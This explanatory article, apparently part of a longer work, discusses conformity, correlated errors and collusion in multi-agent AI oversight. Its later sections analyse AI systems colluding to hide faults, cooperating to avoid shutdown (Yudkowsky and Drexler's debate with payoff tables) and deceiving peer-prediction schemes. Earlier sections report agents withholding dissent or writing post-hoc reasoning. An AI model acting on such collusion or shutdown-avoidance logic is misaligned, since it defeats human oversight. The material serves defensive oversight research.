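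Yao and colleagues also varied agreeableness, using eight sets of instructions ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". The least accurate groups usually consisted of very agreeable agents. The most accurate often combined troublemakers and peacemakers, though one pair of different models did best when both were troublemakers. The best and worst instructions differed by at most 5.9 percentage points in accuracy. Agreeableness therefore affects accuracy, but a developer can't expect to solve the problem by telling agents to be more independent.

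Agents may also treat the number of matching answers as evidence. The scripted agents in Ni and Zou's experiment offered no arguments, yet three of them could persuade up to 90% of agents, while a single one persuaded at most 10%. Larger groups were not always more persuasive, however, as Gemma gave way to three scripted agents 25% of the time but to five only 8%.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave difficult mathematics and science problems to groups of ten copies of a model. Agents adopted the most common answer among the others between 26.5% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. Most of this effect appeared when agents read only a few other answers. On the mathematics problems, agents running on a Qwen model adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time after reading two other answers and 73.4% after reading nine.

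Agents abandoned some right answers without conforming to each other. Agents running on the Ministral model abandoned 70% of their right answers in mathematics after reading the others' work, but they agreed with each other less than when they revised alone. The length of the text may have confused them. The group was right 48.3% of the time when its members revised alone, 31.3% when they read solutions to unrelated problems, and 20.7% when they read each other's solutions.

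Agents' reasoning can also persuade other agents to change their answers. Batra and colleagues showed agents either only the others' final answers or only their reasoning, then measured how likely each agent was to adopt the other answer relative to keeping its own. For a Qwen model, seeing the answer alone made adoption about 1.8 times as likely, and seeing the reasoning alone made it about 3.7 times as likely. The experiment did not measure whether the reasoning was sound.

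An agent may write its explanation after it has decided. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them choose before writing any reasoning. Among agents in discussion, 48.5–65.4% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 12.6–35.4% of agents reconsidering alone. In the software example, the third copy might settle on "approve" as soon as it reads the other answers, then write that the login check is probably elsewhere. A programmer who read only that explanation could wrongly believe the copy had looked for the check.

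In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish agents that were persuaded from those that only went along. In each round, they recorded an agent's public statement and also asked it the same question separately, telling it that nobody would see the answer. They counted dissent as withheld when an agent had privately disagreed with the majority but then publicly stated the majority's answer. If its private answer changed too, they said the agent had *internalized* the majority's view.

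Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often than the others, but were more likely to internalize the majority's answer. Models withheld dissent less when instructed to answer honestly and more when instructed to value the group's cohesion. The private answer is also just an output, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that it reveals what a model believes.

### When discussion corrects mistakes

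Mansuri and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when a correct minority can win. Suppose nearly every agent is wrong. In each round, an agent with the right answer withholds it with probability c. If it does, it internalizes the wrong answer with probability a. If it speaks up, its dissent leads others to correct their answers at a net rate γ, which allows for those who change from right to wrong. The correct minority's size is then multiplied in each round by:

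growth = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which happens when c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 27% per round if agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold it 70% of the time.

The researchers tested this with nine language models on tasks that divide the clues among the agents, so that no agent can be sure of the answer from its own clues. On three of the four task sets, discussion helped less as withholding rose further above the calculated critical value. On the fourth, the relation was unclear, and seeing dissent made agents' answers worse on balance.

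Another experiment tested whether withholding dissent causes the loss. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to do so helped only GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed before; the other three models had little hidden dissent.

Discussion helped most on tasks where each private clue ruled out one of the options. An agent with such a clue has a good reason to disagree, and the others can see why. But agents often failed to share the clues that mattered. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. Turning off their reasoning increased the benefit of discussion, mainly because they became less likely to internalize the majority's answer.

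Yao and colleagues also found that discussion could help. On a difficult general-knowledge exam, a group with two copies of a Qwen model and one of a Llama model scored 73.0%, while the better model alone scored 66.5%. Groups of two gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. But three agents can outvote one agent's mistake without discussion, and Batra and colleagues found that discussion brought only a small gain over such a vote.

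Even when individual agents improve, the group may not benefit. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers after reading the others' work and abandoned 6.9% of their right ones. The group's final vote was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the agents revised alone. Discussion is therefore easiest to justify when the agents start with different information. When copies of one model have the same information, revising separately may work as well and leaves their disagreements visible.

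### Recording answers before any exchange

A developer who uses discussion can still preserve the original disagreement by saving each agent's first answer and reasons before it reads anyone else's. Qian's software, for example, has every member choose an answer and write a paragraph explaining it before the discussion starts. It also records each member's current answer after every turn but never shows these records to the other members. An overseer can then see who changed their answer and when.

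If the agents already answer independently in the first round, logging those answers requires no extra calls to the model. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each mathematics answer to 350 tokens, so ten first answers would add at most 3,500 tokens to the log per problem. The discussion used an average of 18,240 tokens with the Qwen model. If a system normally shows each agent the previous agent's answer, the developer has to add a separate round of independent answers, which takes more time and computation.

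The bigger drawback may be the time the overseer spends reviewing disagreements. First answers to hard problems are often wrong, so a log can contain many disagreements that further thought would settle. On the mathematics problems, a single Qwen agent's first answer was right only 25.6% of the time. Letting the agents revise alone before comparing their answers could remove some of these mistakes while keeping the answers independent. In the same test, revising alone used 5,396 tokens per problem, less than a third of what discussion used.

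The log also doesn't show why an agent changed its answer. If the agent learned a decisive fact from another agent, the early disagreement no longer matters. The overseer needs the discussion as well as the first answers, so that she can check whether new evidence came up before the agent changed its answer. In the software example, she would find that the third copy withdrew its objection without any new evidence.

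Developers must also decide whether to keep showing an agent its own first answer. In Ni and Zou's experiment, hiding it made three models give in more often and Llama less often, so developers would have to test this with their own models.

A log of first answers doesn't record doubts that arise later, for example when one agent's argument reveals a problem nobody had noticed. Asking every agent for a private answer in each round, as Mansuri and colleagues did, could catch some of these doubts but requires an extra model call per agent per round.

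## Agreement that comes from shared errors

A log of first answers preserves a disagreement only if the agents disagreed at the start. If three copies of a model all overlook the same fault in a software change, each approves the change before reading the others' answers, and the log shows three separate approvals. This is a *shared error*, the same mistake made by several ensemble members without coordinating.

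### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write separate programs from one specification. A system runs them all on the same input and uses the majority's output. Some systems instead treated disagreement as a sign of a fault. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results, and the flap control system of the Airbus A310 disconnected if its two programs' results differed by more than a set amount. Neither system would respond to an error if both of its programs made the same one.

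The case for the method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, independence means that two of them fail together only about three times in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs, and its results were checked against those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

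The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching.

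Voting still reduced failures, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that an average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a majority of three programs failed on about 40. With independent failures, a majority would have failed on about one. They add that programs with quite different faults could fail on the same input, sometimes because of mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

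The experiment doesn't show how often the programs agreed on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together whenever both were wrong, and each program produced 241 results per input, so two failing programs could still give different outputs. An overseer watching for disagreement would have noticed some of these joint failures.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested. But designers of life-critical systems can't easily show that their own programs are an exception. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems need. The question matters again because language models have made extra versions easy to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version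 programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the method. If one model writes every version, the versions may share even more faults.

### What averaging and disagreement measure

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* sets out the mathematics for an ensemble of judges that score answers. Leaving aside any fixed tendency of a judge to score high or low, each score has three parts:

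score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Suppose an answer deserves a 5, but three judges all overrate it by 2 because it sounds confident. Their individual errors are +1, −1 and 0, so they give it 8, 6 and 7. The average is 7, still 2 too high, because averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one.

The spread of the scores also reflects only the individual errors. If the judges overrated the answer by 4 instead of 2, they would give it 10, 8 and 9, which are exactly as far apart as before. For J judges whose individual errors are independent and equally large:

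variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is the share of each judge's error variance that comes from the shared part. The formula that Batra and colleagues applied to groups of three has this general form:

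effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Nine members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent members. Adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.

The table shows nine judges whose errors each have a variance of 1.

| Correlation between errors | Effective members | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
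|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, their average becomes less accurate and their disagreement shrinks. An overseer who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the ensemble most in the last row, where its average is least reliable.

She can't solve this by analysing the scores more carefully. The judges would also give 8, 6 and 7 to an answer that deserved a 7 and that they did not overrate on average. Any set of scores would stay the same if the answer were better by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount. To tell the two cases apart, she needs outside information, such as a test that runs the code, a known right answer or an expert's opinion, or else a justified assumption about the judges' errors.

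A stronger model can serve as the outside check, but it makes mistakes too. If it underrates an answer by 1 point, every member of the ensemble appears to overrate that answer by 1 point, which looks just like a shared error. A developer could avoid this by using two checks with unrelated errors and counting only the errors that show up against both, but such checks are hard to find. When the researchers compared two judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to put answers in opposite orders.

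### Why selection seeks out shared errors

Shared errors do more damage when a system uses the judges' scores to choose among many candidates, as in best-of-n selection. If the judges overrate some of the answers to a question, the system is more likely to return one of those, though overrating all of them equally doesn't change which answer it picks. A large ensemble averages out most of the individual errors, so the errors that still influence the choice are mainly shared.

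The researchers derive a limit on how much the winning score overstates an answer's quality. It assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, and it leaves out any error that is the same for every candidate:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

K is the number of candidates, and v is the variance of the average's error. The table shows the formula's results for nine judges whose errors each have a variance of 1.

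| Candidates | Limit with independent errors | Limit with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 2.77 |

If the judges' errors were independent, adding judges could bring the limit for 1,000 candidates as close to zero as desired, but with a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges would bring it below 2.63. These are upper limits, so actual overstatement may be smaller, but they show why adding judges can't make up for errors the judges share. This happened in practice with reward-model ensembles whose members all rewarded overlong summaries.

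The researchers also had five judges choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The solution with the highest average score was correct for 10.0% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have found a correct one for 36.7%. Five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one, and none of the more elaborate rules for combining scores was clearly better than the average. The solutions came from a very small model that was seldom right, so the percentages would differ for a stronger one.

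### How often language models make the same mistake

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of them. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models' mistakes overlapped more, using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their final choices.

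Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
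| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The figures in the last column are easy to exceed, because exam writers often include a wrong option that looks right, and two people who had never met might both choose it. But agreement between two models can mislead an overseer whether it comes from their training or from the question.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors. In the HELM data, a pair of models one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Part of the reason might be that the questions strong models still get wrong are those with the most misleading options.

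Shared errors also distort the grades that one model gives another. When a judge model's own answers served as the answer key, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same developer. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

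#### A vote on Colombian law

More recent models show the same pattern. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model alone (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

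Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting failed to beat the best model because the models' errors were correlated. The weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, but they don't explain most of the loss. If 15 models with these accuracies had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

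The agreement was still informative. All 15 models answered 95 of the questions correctly and all 15 missed 5, so their unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. An overseer could have concentrated on the other 205 questions, which some models got right and others got wrong, but she would still have had two-thirds of the test to check.

Some shared failures occurred because the questions required information the models didn't have. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling from after their training. Changing the models would not have helped with these questions, but providing the missing documents might have.

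#### Estimates that cluster around the wrong number

Multiple-choice questions don't show how far apart two answers are. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, therefore used *Fermi questions*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of golf balls that fit in a bus. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They measured each error in powers of ten and divided it into three parts:

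error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + the variation in one answer

If the right number is 10,000 and every instance answers close to a million, the usual error on the question is large and the variation is small. Resampled answers agree closely, but they are about 100 times too high. Instances of one model share both the overall bias and the usual error on the question, so these errors don't cause disagreement between instances, and averaging their answers doesn't remove them.

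A typical model's usual error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance in its errors across questions. By the formula for effective members, 30 instances were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74–79% if the answers had been scattered around the right number. Answers from different models had a lower correlation, 0.59, but 30 of them would still be equivalent to only about 1.65 independent answers.

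The instances were independent in the usual sense. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič controlled for question and run, one instance's deviation from the average gave almost no information about another's. But the model's answers were usually centred on the wrong number, so a developer can run instances with no communication between them and still get agreement that is weak evidence of accuracy.

Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern accounted for only about 17% of the variance in the usual errors on individual questions. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the usual errors almost unchanged, so an overseer would have seen much closer agreement with almost no gain in accuracy.

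### Whether models from different developers help

Choosing ensemble members from different developers may reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, made the same mistakes more often. But *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs from different lines of pretrained models gave the same wrong answer slightly more often than pairs from the same line.

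The other two studies also bear on the question, but they measured different things.

| Models compared | Measure | Effect of a shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models on Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Same developer: +6.6 points. Same design: +7.6 points |
| 71 models on HELM | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Same developer: +2.2 points |
| 9 models with up to 3 billion parameters | Same wrong answer, beyond the rate expected from independent errors | Shared lineage: 10.3 points. No shared lineage: 11.6 points |
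| 15 models on Colombian law | Same option chosen, right or wrong | Models grouped by accuracy, not by developer |
| 15 models on Fermi questions | Correlation between numerical errors | No clear difference between related and unrelated models |

The Colombian result is weak evidence on shared errors because the measure also counts agreement on right answers. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Opus was also closer to Gemini in accuracy, and two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right.

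The comparison by Rozza and colleagues does count wrong answers, but its nine models make only 36 pairs, and six of the nine belong to the Qwen family. Its two averages also don't separate the effect of lineage from that of accuracy. Two of the models did little or no better than guessing, and their scattered mistakes could have hidden an effect of lineage. The 349 models on Hugging Face make more than 60,000 pairs, and the analysis of them accounted for each model's accuracy, so it is the stronger evidence that a shared origin matters, at least for models whose weights are public.

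Sharing a developer adds little to the overlap in models' errors. On HELM, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time if they came from different developers and about 62% if they came from the same one. Two models from Google and Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer who wants ensemble members with different errors therefore can't rely on choosing models from different companies. She can test candidates on relevant questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.

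Even a well-chosen mixture may not outperform its best member. On the Fermi questions, teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of a single model, but no mixture improved on the most accurate model. A mixture might still be worth running for its disagreements, since copies of one model produced so few useful disagreements.

### Learning which members to trust

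Another approach keeps the same models but gives some more weight than others. Rozza and colleagues estimate each model's reliability without knowing any right answers. Their method works as follows:

1. It begins by assuming that every model is equally reliable.
2. It uses these reliabilities to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be right.
3. It raises the reliability of models that favoured the likely answers and lowers that of the others.
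4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

On 1,560 questions, this method was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. Part of the gain over the vote came from using eight samples per model instead of one answer. The method was especially useful when the right answer was not the single most popular one. It got 55.5% of these questions right, while the vote got 6.2% right, all in cases where the right answer tied for most popular.

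The calculation assumes that models make mistakes independently, so it counts every matching answer as new evidence. Its average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, far above its accuracy of 76.9%. An overseer who used this confidence to decide which answers to check would check too few. Rozza and colleagues tried to correct the assumption by allowing for a wrong answer that several models might all give. The change lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

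Without an outside check, the method can fail on small groups. When the researchers gave each model's samples less weight, it broke down in 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models and was right only 15.8% of the time. It had estimated that all three models were usually wrong, so it favoured the answers they supported least. That estimate fitted the pattern of answers better than the models' real reliabilities did.

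### Requiring separate reporters to agree

The Alignment Research Center has considered using agreement to find out what an AI model knows. A developer could separately train several *reporters*, which are models that answer questions about another model's knowledge, and accept an answer only when they all give it. This would work if dishonest reporters went wrong in different ways, because they would then agree only on the truth.

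The objection is that all the reporters may learn the same wrong way to answer. If a developer trains them on questions that people have already answered, a reporter can do equally well by reporting the other model's knowledge or by predicting what a person would believe. If most reporters learn to predict people's beliefs, their answers will agree even when people are mistaken.

In the software example, the other model might contain the information that a change exposes customer records, while human reviewers would think the change is safe. Every reporter trained to match the reviewers would output "safe", and training more reporters on the same answers would only produce more agreement. The developer would have to test the reporters on changes whose faults she had confirmed another way, for example by trying to reach the records without logging in.

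## Agreement that comes from collusion

If three copies of a model approve a faulty software change, they may all have missed the fault. They may instead have noticed it and approved the change anyway to get it through, which would be collusion. Their recorded verdicts would be the same in both cases.

What the overseer should do next depends on why the members agreed. If they share an error, supplying a missing document or adding a differently trained model may correct it. Neither helps if the members are hiding what they know, so the overseer has to change what they gain by hiding it or take the decision away from them. Running the code could expose the fault in either case, but it would not show why all three copies approved it.

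Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) explain in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that shared training data, similar designs or common surroundings can make agents look coordinated when they aren't. Price-fixing companies sometimes leave minutes of their meetings, but AI agents may leave no comparable record. An auditor can replay a case without letting the agents communicate, though the result is hard to interpret. If the agents still agree, they may share an error or may be coordinating without messages. If they stop agreeing, the messages influenced their answers, but that isn't proof of collusion, because agents in ordinary discussions also adopt a majority's wrong answer without any plan to deceive.

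### What faked agreement requires

A group can keep up a false answer only if three things hold:

1. The members have a common interest. Each prefers the result of the false answer to what it would otherwise get.
2. Each member has some reason to expect that the others will go along.
3. No member gains more by reporting the others.

Members can form that expectation by communicating or by coordinating tacitly. Companies, for example, can fix prices at a secret meeting, or they can watch each other's prices and match them without speaking. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to set prices above competitive levels. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had programmed them to collude.

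Copies of one model may not need to watch each other to collude, because each could reasonably expect the others to decide as it does in the same situation.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this expectation. Suppose a member gains 10 points if a plot succeeds, loses 1 if another member reports it, and gains 1 for reporting it. If s is the chance that all the others stay silent, then:

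expected gain from silence = 10s − (1 − s)

Silence has a higher expected score than reporting when s is above 2/11, or about 18%. A member that is certain the others will stay silent would report them only for a reward of more than 10 points. An overseer can therefore discourage collusion by raising the reward for reporting, lowering what members could gain from the plot, or making them less sure that the others will stay silent.

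### When one report is enough

Suppose ten instances know about a plot, a single report would stop it, and each instance has a 0.2 probability of reporting. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 0.8 regardless of how many instances there are.

The table also includes a group split evenly between two models. Instances of the same model always make the same decision, but the two models decide independently.

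| Instances | Chance of no report: all independent | Two models | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 64% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 64% | 80% |

Whether copies of one model are independent depends on where the 20% chance of a report comes from. If the model reports in one sample out of five because of random sampling, ten samples give ten separate chances of a report. If the 20% instead reflects the overseer's uncertainty about whether this model would ever report a plot, running it ten times still gives her only one chance.

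She could try to find out by staging many plots and counting the reports, but a model that recognizes a staged plot might report it and stay silent about a real one.

More instances also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent instances wrongly reports a plot in 2% of harmless cases, at least one will do so in about 18% of them.

### Drexler's case for varied systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that developers can readily prevent collusion among highly capable question-answering systems. Drexler adapted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

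| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The rest can still succeed | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any member can contact any other | Information passes through a few fixed routes |
| Interaction | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others mostly can't see |
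| Knowledge of these conditions | Everyone has it | Members lack it |

Drexler thinks developers already have practical reasons to create the conditions in the last column. Competing proposals improve answers, and varied critics catch mistakes. Developers can also use fixed models that keep no memory between questions, and train each one only on what its task requires.

In the software example, one model could write the change while several others, trained differently, earn rewards for finding faults. If the models colluded to hide the customer-records fault, any one critic could expose it by telling the programmer how to reach the records without logging in, because she could try it herself. If she couldn't check the claim, she would have to decide whether to believe one critic over all the other models.

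The argument assumes that developers can obtain members that really differ. In an online discussion of Drexler's proposal, one participant doubted that this was practical. Language models learn from much of the same text, systems connected to the internet are hard to isolate from each other, and copies of a model may have no reason to betray one another. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often choose the same wrong option, which adds to the doubt, although models can share mistakes without sharing a goal.

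Drexler replied that a developer should often treat several copies as a single source of information. He also stressed that he was answering the claim that capable systems will inevitably collude. One workable design is enough to refute that claim, even if many others fail. But a developer needs evidence that her own design works.

She also needs the critics to act on the incentives she gives them. A critic rewarded in training for finding faults may have learned to pursue a different goal. Hubinger gave a similar warning about networks trained to decide when to ask a human.

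### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects highly capable AI to escape human control, rejected the argument in the same discussion. He imagined 20 systems much more intelligent than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it would be arrogant for a less intelligent designer to expect betrayal.

In Yudkowsky's account, the systems can cooperate without similar goals or a prior agreement. Each one considers the range of systems it might be dealing with, predicts how they would reason, and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return. People can't take part because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough. If people could, he added, they wouldn't need many systems to watch each other, because they could bargain with one.

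Drexler wanted something closer to a theorem before researchers dismissed a promising approach. Yudkowsky replied that such a proof was unlikely. He granted that some possible set of 20 systems would betray each other, but said that what matters is which systems current training methods can produce.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that each system has goals beyond its assigned task and can predict the others accurately. Drexler questions whether capable systems need such goals, since a model can be very good at prediction or engineering design without pursuing anything of its own. A system without goals of its own has no reason to collude. But developers also train models to pursue objectives over many steps, so this reply doesn't apply to every system they may build.

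Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he doubted that such systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thought they could, by helping people design and build defences first.

Yudkowsky also saw a danger in the oversight work itself, because systems that look for each other's deceptions have to reason about minds. He thought it would be safer, though still not safe, to build one system that works on a narrow engineering problem and to stop the project if the system starts reasoning about minds.

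### Whether the systems' interests are opposed

Another participant argued that AI systems with different long-term goals would be rivals, because they would want the same resources. Any alliance between them would last only until one could defeat the other. On this view, a system might just as well join people against another AI.

Yudkowsky endorsed a reply based on the payoffs. Suppose two systems each value control of the world's resources at 1 and anything else at 0.

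| Outcome | First system | Second system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system wins control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second system wins control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two AIs cooperate to avoid being shut down and then have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5, compared with 0 if they don't cooperate and people shut them down. They are rivals over who wins, but both want to avoid being shut down.

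Exactly opposed goals would remove this common interest. Each system would lose as much if the other won as it would gain by winning itself, so an equal chance of either outcome would be worth no more to it than a shutdown. Yudkowsky accepted that one such system might betray the other, but he doubted that developers could control a model's goals so precisely. The other participant thought reversing a goal would be easy. Debate gives two systems exactly opposed rewards, but that doesn't guarantee they learn exactly opposed goals.

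The participant who expected rivalry also thought that people probably could not shut down systems so much more capable than themselves. Without the last row, the total is always 1, so the systems have nothing to gain jointly. But people who had lost the power to shut systems down would have little to offer as allies.

An overseer who keeps that power can use it selectively. Suppose she promises to shut down the plotters but spare a system that reports them. If the system values being spared at 0.6 and expects 0.5 from the plot, it does better to report. If it values being spared at only 0.4, it does better to stay silent. The system also has to believe she will keep her promise.

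### Two debaters or a large ensemble

A commenter in a separate discussion took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's, agreeing with Drexler that a careful design could make collusion very unlikely, but thought it would need a large ensemble. The commenter expected the probability of collusion between two unrestricted players, as in a debate, to approach 1 as the systems became more capable.

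Only two members of a debate could report a hidden flaw, and in the reporting example both stay silent 64% of the time even when they decide independently. A large ensemble has many more chances to report the flaw, but only if its members decide separately, because a hundred copies that all make the same decision would be no more likely to report the flaw than one copy.

The same commenter suggested giving AI systems roles in which dishonesty can do little harm. Some search programs use guesses to decide where to look first, then check every possibility that the guesses haven't safely ruled out. An AI system that supplies bad guesses can slow the search, but it can't make the program accept a wrong answer. This works only for problems whose answers an ordinary program can verify.

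### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

An overseer may not know which answers are true, but she can still try to make honesty pay. *Peer prediction*, which economists developed for surveys and online ratings, rewards a report for helping to predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
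2. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability that one participant, the target, would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads the answer of a different participant, the source, and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns a score for the change.
5. The participants trade roles until each has been the source and the target with every other participant.

The score is:

source's score = ln P(target's answer, after reading the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer, before reading it)

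Suppose the question is why a program crashes. The expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 20%, then 60% after reading the source's explanation. The source scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. If the explanation had misled the expert and lowered the probability to 10%, the source would have scored ln(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69.

A participant who understands a problem can help the expert predict both right answers and common mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but people who get it wrong have much more trouble predicting the right answer. Scoring the expert with a proper scoring rule also encourages honest probabilities.

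#### How well it worked

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

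In another test, two instances of the same model answered each question, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. The method often scored the honest instance higher, but the result depended heavily on the expert.

| Expert | Participants | Honest instance scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 53.1% |
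| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% |

Across the main experiments, peer prediction resisted deception better when the participants were much larger than the expert. It still worked when they were more than 100 times larger, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say. A capable juror can work out much of it alone, but a weaker one depends on an informant, so honest testimony helps more and misleading testimony does more damage. The informant's score is therefore a better measure of its honesty when the juror is weaker.

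A method that resists deception can still be inaccurate, and this method's accuracy varied by subject. The average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer would have to test the method on questions from her own field with known answers.

#### Why the proofs don't cover a group

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an *equilibrium* when everyone has the same background beliefs, meaning that no participant can expect a higher score by lying if all the others are honest. Honesty also gives the highest expected score of any equilibrium in this case. When beliefs differ, a large and varied enough pool of participants and experts makes honesty approximately an equilibrium.

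These theorems cover one deceiver among honest participants. If several participants distort their answers in similar ways, their answers can still predict each other. The theorems also include no reward other than the score, so they don't show what a participant would do if a successful plot were worth more to it than its score.

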